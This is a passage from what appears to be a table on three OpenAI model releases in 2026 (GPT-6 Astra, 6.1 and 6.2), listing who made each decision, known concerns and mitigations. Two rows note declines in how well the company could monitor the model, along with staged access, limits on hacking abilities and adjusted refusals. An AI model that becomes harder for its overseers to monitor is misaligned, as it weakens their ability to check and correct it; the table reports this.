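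| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI; no person named | A known decline in how well the company could monitor the model | Staged access; limits on hacking abilities |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI; Jain gave the reasons | None known in this decision | A withdrawn release, but no evidence that anyone expected a refusal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | OpenAI; no person named | A second decline in monitoring; less complete reporting than GPT-6 Astra | Adjusted refusals; stronger safeguards |
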